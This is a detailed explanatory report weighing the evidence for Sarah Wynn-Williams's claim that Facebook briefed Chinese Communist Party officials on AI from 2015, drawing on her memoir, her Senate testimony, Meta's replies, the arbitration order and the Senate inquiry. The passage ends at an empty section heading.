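# Sarah Wynn-Williams's claim that Meta briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence

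## What does Wynn-Williams say Facebook did?

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a New Zealand lawyer and former diplomat, worked on public policy at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) from 2011 to 2017. She says that from as early as 2015, Facebook staff briefed officials of China's ruling Communist Party (CCP) on new technologies, including artificial intelligence, to get the company into the Chinese market. She worded the claim this way under oath before a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. A month earlier, she had published a memoir, *Careless People*, with a related but looser account. Before that, she had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors. The AI claim takes up a few sentences of a much larger accusation about censorship and user data, and its wording changed from one version to the next.

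### Her job at Facebook

In late 2010, while working at New Zealand's embassy in Washington, Wynn-Williams proposed to the Facebook executive Marne Levine that the company hire her as a kind of diplomat. Levine said Facebook had neither the time nor the resources. Then the Arab Spring began, protesters organised on Facebook, and within weeks Levine called back. In *Complaint*, her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she started on 5 July 2011 as a manager of global public policy and was dismissed on 24 August 2017 as a director. That is a little over six years, though she told the Senate "nearly seven". She says Facebook fired her in retaliation after she accused her superior, Joel Kaplan, of sexual harassment. The company cleared Kaplan and said it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

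According to the lawsuit, Kaplan insisted in January 2017 that Wynn-Williams temporarily oversee Facebook's China policy. She therefore took over this work about two years after the earliest briefings she describes, and held the job for less than eight months.

Wynn-Williams already knew about Facebook's plans for China before then. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the 2025 hearing, said that she had arranged meetings between Facebook's leaders and heads of government and had "heard their plans for China", according to *Transcript*, Lima-Strong's (2025) record of the session for the site Tech Policy Press. She described the China effort as something she had worked on, but also said that Facebook restricted knowledge of it to staff who needed to know. Much of what she knows about 2015 probably comes from documents, and she presents it that way in her memoir.

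### Why Facebook wanted China

The Chinese government has blocked Facebook since 2009. Barrett (2025) writes in *The Thing About Facebook*, a review of the memoir for the legal site Lawfare, that Facebook depends on advertising, advertisers want users, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, put user growth ahead of everything else. China, with well over a billion people, was therefore a tempting market. Wynn-Williams told the senators that Zuckerberg personally led the attempt to enter China, learned Mandarin and travelled there more than to any other country.

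The attempt was code-named Project Aldrin, after the astronaut Buzz Aldrin. Engadget's *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool* reports that Facebook formed a team in 2014 to create a version of Facebook that would comply with Chinese law. Liberty Nation's *Whistleblower Exposes Zuckerberg’s Censorship Concessions to China* dates the team to 2015, but the earlier date has better support. Alec Muffett, a former Facebook engineer, remembers Aldrin as a strategic goal already well under development by mid-2014, because it became a possible obstacle to Muffett's own work on a Facebook address on Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a site. Management first had to satisfy itself that Tor was "not an anti-Chinese thing".

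Facebook mostly offered Beijing control. In a 2014 email that Barrett quotes, a member of the privacy staff wrote that Facebook would agree to let Beijing see the data of its users in China, and that this would cover people in Hong Kong too. According to the memoir, negotiations picked up in 2015, and Facebook engineers built a censorship system that could detect forbidden terms and catch posts that were spreading widely. Facebook also proposed a "chief editor" with power over what people in China could see. The two sides never reached an agreement, and Facebook had given up by 2019.

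The alleged briefings were part of this courtship. Wynn-Williams says technical know-how was something else Facebook could offer, as part of what it called a "value proposition" for the CCP in its own documents.

### From the SEC complaint to the Senate

Wynn-Williams filed her 78-page SEC complaint in April 2024. In it she accuses executives of having "stonewalled and provided nonresponsive or misleading information to investors and American regulators", as quoted by Liberty Nation. Engadget, drawing on the Washington Post's report on the complaint, lists the Aldrin team and the censorship system among her allegations. The press accounts don't make clear whether the complaint mentions AI. If it doesn't, that would be only weak evidence against her claim about the AI briefings, because the SEC is concerned with what companies hide from shareholders, and a secret plan to hand over user data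 is a more obvious case of that than a technical talk by engineers.

Wynn-Williams also discussed censorship in interviews around the book's release. According to Fortune (2025), she told the BBC that Facebook had worked "hand in glove" with Beijing and that Zuckerberg had considered hiding viral posts until Chinese officials had reviewed them. Pan Macmillan's announcement, *Macmillan to publish shocking memoir by Former Meta Executive*, instead opens with leaders who wanted "growth at any cost", and the description of the American edition on the library service OverDrive opens with private jets, world leaders and misogyny.

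The memoir came out on 11 March 2025. Barrett quotes the passage closest to the later claim, in which Wynn-Williams describes internal documents about China. She writes of the Chinese side receiving detailed explanations of "precisely how the technology functions, of algorithms and photo tagging and facial recognition". She had thought nobody outside Facebook would ever learn these trade secrets. She adds that "Facebook is providing engineers to demonstrate" and offering ideas on how to adapt the settings to the government's needs, which she calls "white-glove service for the CCP".

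In the book, Facebook engineers explain technology to the Chinese government, and some of that technology was AI by any ordinary definition. Facebook suggested whom to tag in a photo using face-recognition software, which learns from examples. The passage is less specific than Wynn-Williams's later testimony. She gives no date, names no engineer or official, and does not mention American competitors or use the words "artificial intelligence". The engineers show how Facebook's own product works and how the company could adjust it to suit the authorities, which any firm would have to do in some form for a government that meant to control its service. The book has no citations or source notes, as Barrett complains, so a reader cannot tell which document or year the passage draws on.

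A month later, Wynn-Williams made a much sharper claim in her written statement to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism: "Meta started briefing the Chinese Communist Party as early as 2015." She said the briefings "focused on critical emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence" and that the "explicit goal" was "to help China outcompete American companies." She also said one can draw a "straight line" from the briefings to recent reports that China is developing AI for military use based on Llama, the family of language models that Meta first released in 2023 and that outsiders can download and adapt.

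The passage in the book doesn't mention the year, the term "artificial intelligence", the American rivals or the military consequence. She was most likely describing the same dealings in different words, since facial recognition and photo tagging came up again when senators asked her what the briefings covered. The setting had also changed. By April 2025 Washington was worried about Chinese AI, and she began her statement by telling the senators that the United States was in a "high-stakes AI arms race against China".

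Two details of Wynn-Williams's wording affect how much weight her statement deserves. The first is the word "explicit", which implies that somebody at Facebook wrote the goal down or said it aloud. The one internal document she quotes at that point contains a sales pitch about "help[ing] China increase global influence and promote the China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival, but doesn't mention AI or beating American firms. The second is her choice of verbs. She writes "I witnessed" about the censorship tools and "I watched" about the decision to give the CCP access to user data, but she uses no such verb for the briefings and doesn't say anywhere in the statement that she attended one.

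Wynn-Williams's lawsuit of June 2026 has three paragraphs on China, which mention neither AI nor the briefings. They cover access to user data, an internal warning that Facebook's answers to data requests could lead to "death, torture and incarceration", and the blocking of Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire and critic of the CCP. The omission is at most weak evidence that she has retreated from the AI claim, because the suit is mainly about her severance agreement and the arbitration order that bars her from disparaging Meta, and it did not need that claim.

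### The five parts of the claim

The Senate testimony is the fullest version, and it runs together several assertions that could be true or false separately:

- Occurrence: Facebook staff gave briefings to Chinese officials, starting as early as 2015.
- Content: the briefings dealt with emerging technologies, and artificial intelligence was one of them.
- Audience: the people who received them were officials of the CCP, a name Wynn-Williams uses for party and state officials alike.
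- Purpose: Facebook gave the briefings to win entry to the Chinese market, and what it offered in exchange was help for China in competing with American companies.
- Effect: the briefings advanced Chinese AI, including AI for military use.

A Facebook policy director with the China files could know whether such meetings took place, what was said, who was briefed and why, or at least hold documents on them. But Wynn-Williams left the company more than five years before Llama existed, so her "straight line" claim about the meetings' effect is an inference from public reports. That inference could be wrong even if her account of every briefing is correct.

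### What senators and reporters added

Before Wynn-Williams spoke, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the full Judiciary Committee, gave a broader version of the claim in his opening statement. According to the transcript that Lima-Strong published, he said she had disclosed that Facebook gave "briefings on artificial intelligence software" to the CCP and the People's Liberation Army, China's military. He also said the company knew the briefings would help the Chinese government advance its AI programme.

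Wynn-Williams did not say in her own testimony that the army was at the briefings. In her statement, she described briefings to the CCP and mentioned the military only as a later user of Llama, at the end of the "straight line". When Grassley asked her which officials Facebook had met, she mentioned senior party figures but no soldiers. He may have been drawing on private disclosures that went further than her public ones, or he or his staff may have conflated the briefings with the reports about military use. Nobody at the hearing cleared this up, so Grassley's paraphrase is the only source for the army's presence at the briefings.

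Hawley also stretched the claim. While questioning her about Llama, he said that Facebook was briefing the Chinese government, including CCP officials, "on this model". That would date the briefings to 2023 or later, after she had left the company. She had not alleged this, but she did not correct him. She answered his next question, about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, by referring to press reports.

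News coverage condensed her claims further. *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (Ortutay, 2025), an Associated Press story, appeared in Fortune under a headline that continued "in AI race". Wynn-Williams put Meta's China business at $18 billion and said the company had helped China with AI, but she did not say that the AI help had built the business. Some other reports referred to briefings on "US AI efforts", which sounds like a government programme or the work of the whole American industry. The technologies she has named, such as photo tagging, facial recognition and data centres, were ones that Facebook itself used.

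## What evidence is there that the briefings took place?

The public evidence that Facebook privately briefed Chinese officials on AI is almost entirely Wynn-Williams's own account. Related claims are better supported. Internal papers and press reports from the time show Facebook dealing with senior party officials and planning technical systems to suit them.

### Her answers under questioning

Wynn-Williams was firmest in her claim that the briefings took place. In Lima-Strong's transcript, Hawley asks whether Facebook executives or other employees ever briefed members of the CCP, and she replies that they did, "regularly". She also agrees that they exchanged information with the party.

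When Hawley asked for topics, Wynn-Williams called the range "incredibly broad". She said some meetings involved Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then his second-in-command, and in others "regular engineers" gave briefings on technology such as facial recognition. She also named photo tagging, the live video service Facebook Live, building data centres, and the Open Compute Project, which five Chinese companies had joined and which Facebook uses to share designs for data-centre hardware. Facial recognition and photo tagging are AI, but live video and data centres are not, even if AI software can run in a data centre. The Open Compute Project is weak evidence of any briefing, because its members are companies and it publishes its designs.

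Hawley then asked Wynn-Williams whether, "informal discussions" aside, Facebook had to her knowledge actually briefed CCP members on AI. She said yes. When he asked whether this had happened once or regularly, she called that "a great area of investigation for your committee". She had given Grassley a similar reply a few minutes earlier, when he asked what information and technology Facebook had provided in its AI briefings. She told him the company employed some of the best minds of a generation, so nobody was better placed to teach the party about AI, and she referred him to the Senate's own investigation for the extent of the teaching.

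She therefore swore that AI briefings took place, but she gave no date, place, speaker or attendee for any of them. Hawley's question included the phrase "to your knowledge", so her answer could be based on what she learned from documents or colleagues.

Blumenthal asked a narrower question, whether Facebook had shared information about facial recognition, AI models and other sensitive technologies with Chinese security officials. Wynn-Williams did not answer yes or no. She said Zuckerberg's greatest trick had been to wrap himself in the American flag while building a business in China. When Blumenthal then asserted that Zuckerberg had disclosed technologies that helped China to watch its citizens, she spoke about the flag again. Her answers can't count as testimony that security officials received AI briefings.

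Wynn-Williams may have been vague because she knew less about the AI briefings than about censorship, or because she was keeping the details for Senate staff, to whom she had already made disclosures. Fear of the arbitration order might explain some of the vagueness, since Meta was seeking $50,000 for each disparaging statement. That seems less likely, because in the same session she gave damaging details about censorship, including that Chinese officials had tested Facebook's censorship tool and wanted to be confident that it could filter images.

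There may be other witnesses. Wynn-Williams told Senator Dick Durbin that former colleagues had contacted her since the revelations and said "I was in those meetings". She didn't name them or specify the meetings. Durbin had asked about people who "didn't sell out", and she was describing staff who had objected to what the company was doing, so the colleagues may have meant internal discussions rather than briefings with Chinese officials.

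Her account has at least been fairly consistent. In March 2025, before the hearing, she told the BBC that other governments often asked how Facebook's software worked and were told that the information was proprietary. For the Chinese, she said, "the curtain was pulled back" and engineers walked officials through "every aspect" of the products. In another interview, Global Player's *Inside the murky world of Facebook*, she described officials setting tests for the engineers. Publicity for the book, quoted in ChannelNews' *Did Meta Help China Develop Censorship Tools?*, also mentions "briefings to CCP officials on new technologies like artificial intelligence". These versions make it less likely that she invented the briefings for the Senate, but they can't corroborate each other because they all come from her.

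### The value proposition

Wynn-Williams told Hawley that Facebook had written documents called value propositions, which set out what a customer would gain from a deal, "to be put before the CCP". The customer here was the Chinese government, which could decide whether to let Facebook into the country.

Wynn-Williams told Grassley that Facebook offered to use its expertise to help China avoid relying on American firms such as Cisco, which makes network equipment, and IBM, which sells computing systems. She said the company also offered to show the Chinese how to build more efficient data centres and to help engineers understand technology like photo tagging. The phrase about promoting the "China Dream" was part of the same pitch. SuperSummary's *Careless People*, a study guide to the memoir, adds that Facebook offered surveillance.

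If Wynn-Williams has described the papers correctly, they are good evidence of what Facebook was prepared to offer, but weaker evidence of what it delivered. A company can draft a pitch and never present it, or present it and never provide the services. The memoir passage that Barrett quotes comes closer to describing delivery, since it mentions detailed explanations for the Chinese side and engineers demonstrating the technology. But Wynn-Williams is paraphrasing documents in the present tense, and a plan for a demonstration could read much the same as a report of one.

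Domino Theory's review of the memoir says Wynn-Williams came across the value proposition in 2017, while she was running the China team. She had not wanted that job, and according to SuperSummary, she had just chosen to run Latin America rather than Asia to avoid China.

Wynn-Williams probably knows about the 2015 briefings mainly from files. If so, her account still has value. Employees who wrote about a meeting at the time had no book to sell or lawsuit to win, and their notes may be more reliable than anyone's memory ten years later. As the director responsible for China, she would also have known how to interpret them. But her testimony would then depend mostly on those files, and outsiders can't judge it properly without seeing them. Her phrase "as early as 2015" may simply reflect the date of the oldest relevant document she found.

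Barrett reports that Wynn-Williams kept many emails and slide decks when she left the company. At the hearing, she offered Grassley the documents that mentioned American firms, and he said he would appreciate them. She also offered him more material on the meetings with Chinese officials and told Hawley she could supply the value proposition.

### The documents shown at the hearing

Hawley did have documents to show, and the committee had blacked out the names in them. Three concerned China:

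- Notes of a conversation with a Chinese official, "Mr. Chou" in the transcript, who wanted Facebook to deal with the page of the dissident Guo Wengui. The writer lists possible responses, from doing nothing to doing more than the official expected.
- An internal chat about a "phase zero", in which Facebook would identify the traffic that China already blocked and block it itself. This would test whether the company could recognise all traffic from China. One participant calls it a "good way to build trust".
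- The email from a member of the privacy staff about giving the Chinese government access to Chinese users' data.

None of these concerns a briefing on AI. Hawley also did not display the papers about Cisco and IBM, which bore most directly on this part of her statement. A press release that day from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company’s Stunning Complicity with China* (2025), concentrates on user data, for which he had an email to show on the screen, and does not mention the AI briefings.

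The documents still give some general support to the claim that the briefings took place. The Guo notes show that Facebook was talking to a Chinese official about favours and access, and the company had already admitted part of this. In 2017 its general counsel told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Facebook "did receive a report from representatives of the Chinese government" about Guo's account, but had acted solely on its own policies. Meta's *Careless Reprint* (2025), a rebuttal of the memoir, includes the exchange. Hawley read out an earlier answer from the counsel and called it a lie, without mentioning the later admission.

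The "phase zero" chat shows engineers planning technical work to please Beijing, but not explaining anything to Chinese officials. The most plausible occasion for a briefing in Wynn-Williams's account is the testing of the censorship tool, since officials who wanted to check an image filter would need some idea of how it recognised images. But Meta's rebuttal quotes a 2016 New York Times report, based on three current and former employees, which found "no indication that Facebook has offered it to the authorities in China". This weakens her account, but not by much, because Facebook restricted knowledge of Project Aldrin and the three employees could easily have known about the software without knowing who had tried it.

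Other papers in her collection could contain evidence of the briefings. According to LitCharts, another study guide to the memoir, Facebook ran focus groups to test reactions to hypothetical bad headlines about its work in China, and drafted talking points in case Zuckerberg had to testify before Congress. The guide doesn't list the headlines, but one about teaching AI to the Chinese government would suggest that staff knew of something the company might have to defend.

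Wynn-Williams cannot easily fill these gaps in public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* that she is asking a federal court to lift the arbitration order, which also binds her lawyers. Earlier that year, she sat on a panel at a British literary festival and said nothing. Her failure to produce a briefing paper or an agenda since the hearing is therefore weak evidence that she has none.

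### Meetings on the public record

When Grassley asked which Chinese officials Facebook had met, Wynn-Williams said that Zuckerberg had met Lu Wei. She also said that there were many visits between Beijing and Facebook's Menlo Park headquarters, and that staff had met senior CCP figures, including members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Press reports from the time confirm part of her account.

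Lu Wei, the party official who ran China's internet policy, visited Facebook in December 2014. The World's *China’s Internet censor-in-chief gets a warm welcome at Facebook headquarters* reports that Zuckerberg had a book of Xi Jinping's speeches on the desk. He reportedly told Lu that it was helping Facebook's staff understand "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Paul Mozur, a New York Times reporter, checked the story with somebody who had attended the meeting. The account doesn't mention AI, but it places the country's chief internet regulator in Facebook's offices just before the year in which Wynn-Williams says the briefings began.

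In March 2016 Zuckerberg went to Beijing for the China Development Forum, a government-sponsored conference for business executives and China's ruling elite. He opened in Mandarin and talked about the promise of artificial intelligence, particularly self-driving cars and medical diagnostics, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Meets With China's Propaganda Czar* (2016). This was a public speech with reporters present, and the applications he discussed had little to do with Facebook's products. If "briefing" covered remarks like these, Wynn-Williams's claim would be true but unremarkable.

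On the same trip Zuckerberg met Liu Yunshan, the propaganda chief and a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. According to Reuters, which cited the state news agency Xinhua, Liu praised Facebook's technology and management methods and said he hoped the company would "share experiences" with China's internet companies. This is the closest thing in the public record to a Chinese request for know-how, but a senior official might say the same to any foreign executive out of courtesy, and the remarks Reuters reported don't mention AI.

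These meetings support Wynn-Williams's account of Meta's access to Chinese officials and of the rank of the people involved. They are weak evidence for the AI claim, because they would probably have happened even if Meta's engineers had taught the officials nothing about machine learning. Meta wanted a national ban lifted, so it had reason to talk to the officials who controlled the internet. Lu also had a full schedule of high-level meetings on that American trip, and Zuckerberg was one of many executives at the forum.

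If technical briefings took place, the audience was most likely people who managed censorship. Lu ran internet policy and Liu ran propaganda, so both had a professional interest in what Chinese people could see online. When Blumenthal said that Facebook had developed its censorship tools for "Chinese security officials", Wynn-Williams replied that Communist Party officials had tested the tools. Neither she nor these reports identified anyone from the army, which appears only in Grassley's version of the claim. People who managed censorship would have had more reason to ask how Facebook recognised a face or a banned picture than how to build an AI industry.

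### Market entry or helping China win?

Wynn-Williams's written statement describes an "explicit goal" of helping China outcompete American companies. This could mean that Facebook offered China a competitive advantage in exchange for access to its market, or that Facebook wanted American companies to lose. The evidence for the first interpretation is much better.

Wynn-Williams called the "China Dream" line part of a "sales pitch" for letting Facebook into the market. When Hawley asked why the company was so keen on China, she agreed that it was about profit. That motive would be enough to lead Facebook to offer whatever Beijing valued, even if it had no wish to harm other American firms.

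The offer about Cisco and IBM is the best support for her stronger wording. If Facebook told Chinese officials that it could help them do without two American suppliers, it was proposing to take business away from those suppliers. But replacing a supplier is narrower than outcompeting American companies in general, and she linked the offer to technical expertise and data centres rather than to AI. Only her paraphrase of the offer is public. In Grassley's version, Facebook knew that the briefings would advance China's AI programme, which could be true even if that was never their purpose.

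Wynn-Williams had further chances to explain the goal. Senator Amy Klobuchar read the sentence about outcompeting American companies back to her and asked her to elaborate. She replied that no company had done more than Meta to help China gain a technological advantage, which is a claim about results. When Hawley asked why Facebook would want to help China with AI, she first explained why China would want the help, saying it was trying to build up its own technology companies and would value lessons from the world's brightest minds. She then suggested that a strong Chinese rival could now be useful to Meta, because Meta could present its own openly available models as America's answer. That theory can't explain briefings in 2015, eight years before Meta released Llama.

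Wynn-Williams gave a simpler explanation in her BBC interview, where she said Facebook wanted the officials "upskilled enough" to learn about its products and then test the censored versions. This fits the accounts of her memoir in Domino Theory and SuperSummary, which both list facial recognition and photo tagging among the tools that Facebook built for censorship in China. Its local partner, the Chinese private equity firm Hony Capital, was to carry out the censorship. Facial recognition and photo tagging are also the two clearest examples of AI in her testimony. The officials may well have learned about AI because it was part of the censorship system that Facebook was trying to sell them.

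## How has Meta answered, and what have investigators found?

Meta has called Wynn-Williams's testimony false, but in its main replies it neither admits nor specifically denies that Facebook briefed Chinese officials on AI. A Senate subcommittee says internal records support other parts of her account of the China plan. No official body is known to have reached a finding on the briefings.

### Meta's public statements

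Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony at the hearing "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" in a statement quoted in *Former Facebook exec tells Senate committee company undermined national security with China* (Ortutay, 2025). The company added that Zuckerberg had been public about wanting to offer services in China, that the press had reported the details for over a decade, and that "we do not operate our services in China today".

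All three of those additions could be true even if the briefings took place. A company can announce that it wants to enter a market and still keep its talks with the government private. Meta's lack of a Chinese service in 2025 also has no bearing on what engineers told officials in 2015, when Facebook was trying to launch one. Meta may have meant "riddled with false claims" to cover the AI claim, but it didn't say which claims were false. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reports that the company denied her claims, including help with the AI race, but this is probably the same general denial.

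Meta has also attacked her credibility. On 10 March 2025, the day before the book came out, its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that an investigation at the time of her dismissal had found that she made "misleading and unfounded allegations". That investigation was about Kaplan's alleged harassment, so it didn't test her claims about China. A sound finding that she had invented one accusation would still count somewhat against her others. But Facebook was judging a complaint against one of its own senior executives, and Wynn-Williams says in her lawsuit that it cleared him while she was still gathering documents and a list of witnesses. She also says that she received the highest performance rating available to her in February 2016, and that Kaplan gave her her lowest ever a year later.

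### The rebuttal document

*Careless Reprint*, the document that Meta issued in March 2025, sets claims from the memoir beside older news coverage. Four of them concern China:

- Facebook wanted to operate in China. Meta quotes a 2019 speech in which Zuckerberg said so, and said that the two sides "could never come to agreement on what it would take".
- Facebook tested a "stealth app" there. Meta points to a 2017 New York Times story and to its own comment at the time that it was learning about the country "in different ways".
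- Facebook developed censorship tools for Chinese officials. Meta answers with the 2016 New York Times report on the software.
- Facebook removed the dissident Guo Wengui under Chinese pressure. Meta replies that Guo repeatedly broke its rules.

Meta concedes the first two claims and says only that they are old. On censorship, it relies on the newspaper's finding that the software existed but had not been used. It disputes the alleged motive for its action against Guo, and its account of that action is inconsistent. Meta writes that it unpublished his page and suspended his profile, but in the Senate testimony reprinted in the same response, its general counsel says the block applied to specific posts and not the whole account.

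None of the four items deals with engineers explaining AI to officials. This omission is weak evidence of whether such briefings took place, because Meta's method was to show that the press had already covered a claim, and it couldn't do that for briefings nobody had reported. Wynn-Williams had also not yet testified about them.

### The $18 billion business

Wynn-Williams told the Senate that executives acted in secret to "build an 18 billion dollar business in China". Meta replied that it doesn't operate its services there. Both statements can be true. In its annual report for 2024, Meta attributes about $18 billion of revenue to China, around 11 per cent of its total, based on where its advertisers are. A Chinese online shop can pay Meta to reach buyers in Ohio even though people in China can't normally open Facebook.

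Her figure is therefore sound, but her wording could lead listeners to think that Meta earns $18 billion from users in China. It is also harder to show that courting Beijing built this business, because Facebook never got the entry it wanted and Chinese exporters had their own reasons to advertise abroad. Still, the Chinese government could have obstructed those exporters, so Meta had something to gain from good relations even without a service in the country.

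Meta's wording is also narrow, because "today" leaves out what the company offered earlier. Senate investigators have asked for records on the launch in China of six apps: Colorful Balloons, Flash, Boomerang, Layout, Hyperlapse and MSQRD. Colorful Balloons was the stealth app in the New York Times story. These were minor products compared with Facebook, but the company did offer them in China.

### The arbitration order

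Two weeks after Facebook dismissed her in 2017, Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or its business, and agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. Facebook promised not to issue disparaging statements about her.

When Macmillan announced the memoir in March 2025, Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher about possible defamation. A day later, they began arbitration under Wynn-Williams's severance agreement. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without quick relief, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 12 March he barred her from promoting the book and from making critical comments about Meta, whether or not she believed they were true. He also told her to retract earlier comments as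 far as she could. He had no power over the publishers, who had not signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale.

Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. She says Meta notified her only at a defunct email address, although it served the order at her London home two days later. According to her lawsuit, Gowen made no findings about the contents of the book. But Stone wrote that the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published". That goes further than the order supports, because the order applies to true statements as well as false ones.

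In the arbitration, Meta seeks $50,000 for each breach, but no one had imposed that penalty when Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026. Meta also wants compensatory and punitive damages, and any income from book sales that it can trace to the breaches. In March 2026, it separately asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of Gowen's order, citing public appearances at which she says she never mentioned Meta or the book.

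The order's main effect on the AI claim is that Wynn-Williams can't safely answer a reporter who asks which engineers briefed which officials. It may also have made it harder for Congress to find out. By her account, when Gowen refused to lift the order on 31 March 2025, he indicated that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators", because they might repeat her statements in public. She gave formal testimony nine days later, and Meta declined to say whether it would seek penalties for it. But Senate staff would normally work through names, dates and documents in private conversations, so banning these would hamper the investigation to which she referred the senators for details. A second arbitrator, who is handling the merits of the case, confirmed in March 2026 that she may still talk about AI in general, but warned a month later that she would probably breach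 the order by appearing anywhere she knew her book would be on sale.

Meta's legal case is that she broke an agreement with the company. In August 2026, its lawyers told a federal judge in California that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Stone has also complained that she hid the book project and avoided the usual fact-checking.

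Her lawyers argue that Meta has not sued for defamation because it knows the book is true, but Meta could have other reasons not to sue. She had already signed a promise to stay silent, which Meta could enforce without proving that anything in the book was false. A defamation suit would also have let her lawyers demand Meta's internal files on China, which Meta might want to avoid even if the AI claim were wrong.

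She has better arguments against the agreement itself. She says she signed under duress, because she needed health cover after a life-threatening childbirth and Facebook owed her more than $300,000 in expenses. She says Meta never paid most of that money and so broke the agreement first. She also relies on a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment escape arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute, and on Meta's public promises. In 2018 the company announced that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 its board told shareholders that it didn't require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them from "discussing workplace conduct".

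Those promises help her much more with harassment than with China. Briefing a foreign government isn't "workplace conduct" in the usual sense, and Meta can argue that the severance agreement she signed is not an employment agreement. Her free-speech argument does cover China. She calls the order a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before any court has found the speech unlawful. But the First Amendment limits the government, and Gowen is a private arbitrator, so she also asks the court to declare that no court may enforce his order. She could win on any of these grounds without a judge considering whether the briefings took place.

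Her law firm, Selendy Gay, announced the suit in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), which says she also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues. The merits arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026. It is unclear whether it took place, and no ruling from the federal judge is known. On 4 December, Wilkins still described her as gagged in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (2026). He quotes an essay she had published in the Guardian a week earlier: "So many times I go to say something and just... stop."

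### The Investigations Subcommittee

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg on 1 April 2025, eight days before Wynn-Williams testified. Its Republican chairman, Ron Johnson, signed the letter with Hawley and the senior Democrat, Blumenthal. They said they were reviewing Meta's alleged work on censorship tools for the CCP and its communications with CCP officials.

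In their letter, the senators summarised press reports about the book and the SEC complaint. The reports described a three-year plan from 2014 to enter China, more engagement with the CCP, later plans to build censorship tools with a Chinese partner and provide user data, and censorship of dissidents abroad. The senators then wrote that internal records they had reviewed corroborated "these accounts". This is the strongest official support for any of her claims about China, but the letter does not mention briefings on AI.

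The records may also have come from Wynn-Williams. A press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal, Johnson, & Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration*, attributes the revelations to "whistleblower documents". If these are the papers she kept, the senators had checked her story against internal documents but had not found a second source.

The senators didn't mention the briefings, but they asked for records that could show whether the briefings happened. They gave Meta until 21 April 2025 to produce all records of meetings since January 2014 with Chinese officials, including Lu Wei and the internet regulator he had led. They defined "records" to include calendar entries, minutes, chats and drafts. They also asked for the names and titles of everyone who worked on Project Aldrin. If an engineer flew to Beijing to explain facial recognition, that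 engineer would probably appear in this material.

In their only request that mentions AI, the senators asked for records on the use of Meta's models, including Llama, by China's military, DeepSeek or any instrument of the CCP. Those records could show what Chinese users did with a published model, but not what Facebook staff had told Chinese officials years earlier.

The senators' press offices went further than the letter. The Office of Senator Ron Johnson, in *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration* (2025), described an investigation into alleged work to "provide artificial intelligence (AI) tools, including surveillance software" for the CCP. The letter doesn't mention surveillance software or providing AI tools. Johnson's and Blumenthal's offices also wrote of models developed "by or in collaboration with the CCP", while the letter refers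 to models developed by or with Meta. The offices' wording makes the CCP a developer of the models, but the senators had asked about it as a possible user.

Blumenthal's subheading makes the strongest claim, that the documents reveal Meta "sought to collaborate" with the Chinese government to build AI and censorship tools. A document showing this would be more damaging than evidence of a briefing, because it would mean a joint project. But the release contains no such document. The subheading may well refer to the AI in the censorship system, in which case it adds little to the letter.

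The subcommittee has no known findings on the briefings, and it is unclear what Meta handed over. In June 2026, Wynn-Williams said in her lawsuit that the Senate's investigation was continuing and mentioned a hearing due within weeks. The hearing's title referred to tech companies' effects on "users and families", so the hearing is poor evidence that the China inquiry was making progress.

### Hawley's invitation and her other complaints

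The day after Wynn-Williams testified, Hawley invited Zuckerberg to answer her under oath at a second hearing. The first allegation listed in his letter, published in *We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), was that Facebook had briefed CCP officials on AI, "enabling them to compete effectively against American interests". Wynn-Williams had described that outcome as the company's goal, but Hawley wrote as if the company had achieved it.

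Hawley offered to find a suitable date but didn't issue a subpoena, so Zuckerberg was free to decline. There is no sign that the second hearing took place. If Zuckerberg did stay away, his absence would be weak evidence about the briefings, because he had an antitrust trial starting within days and good reason to avoid hostile questions under oath on any subject.

Wynn-Williams's complaint to the SEC has no known outcome either. Her lawsuit summarises it more fully than the early press reports did. The summary lists allegations about access to user data, the removal of American accounts at China's request, and false testimony to Congress on at least three occasions, but it doesn't mention AI briefings. She filed a second complaint with the Justice Department in March 2025, but the lawsuit doesn't describe its contents. Both agencies usually investigate in private, so a lack of news doesn't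 mean that they have dismissed her allegations. Even if the SEC dropped her complaint, the reason might be that she filed it almost seven years after leaving Facebook, and old conduct is harder to penalise.

She also told the Senate about a shareholder resolution on Meta's activity in China. Its outcome is unclear, but a defeat would not be informative, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can block any proposal. The resolution in her lawsuit is a different one, sponsored in 2022 by a coalition that included her then employer. It asked Meta to comply with a California law against stopping workers from speaking about unlawful acts, and did not concern China.

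## Could the briefings have advanced Chinese AI?

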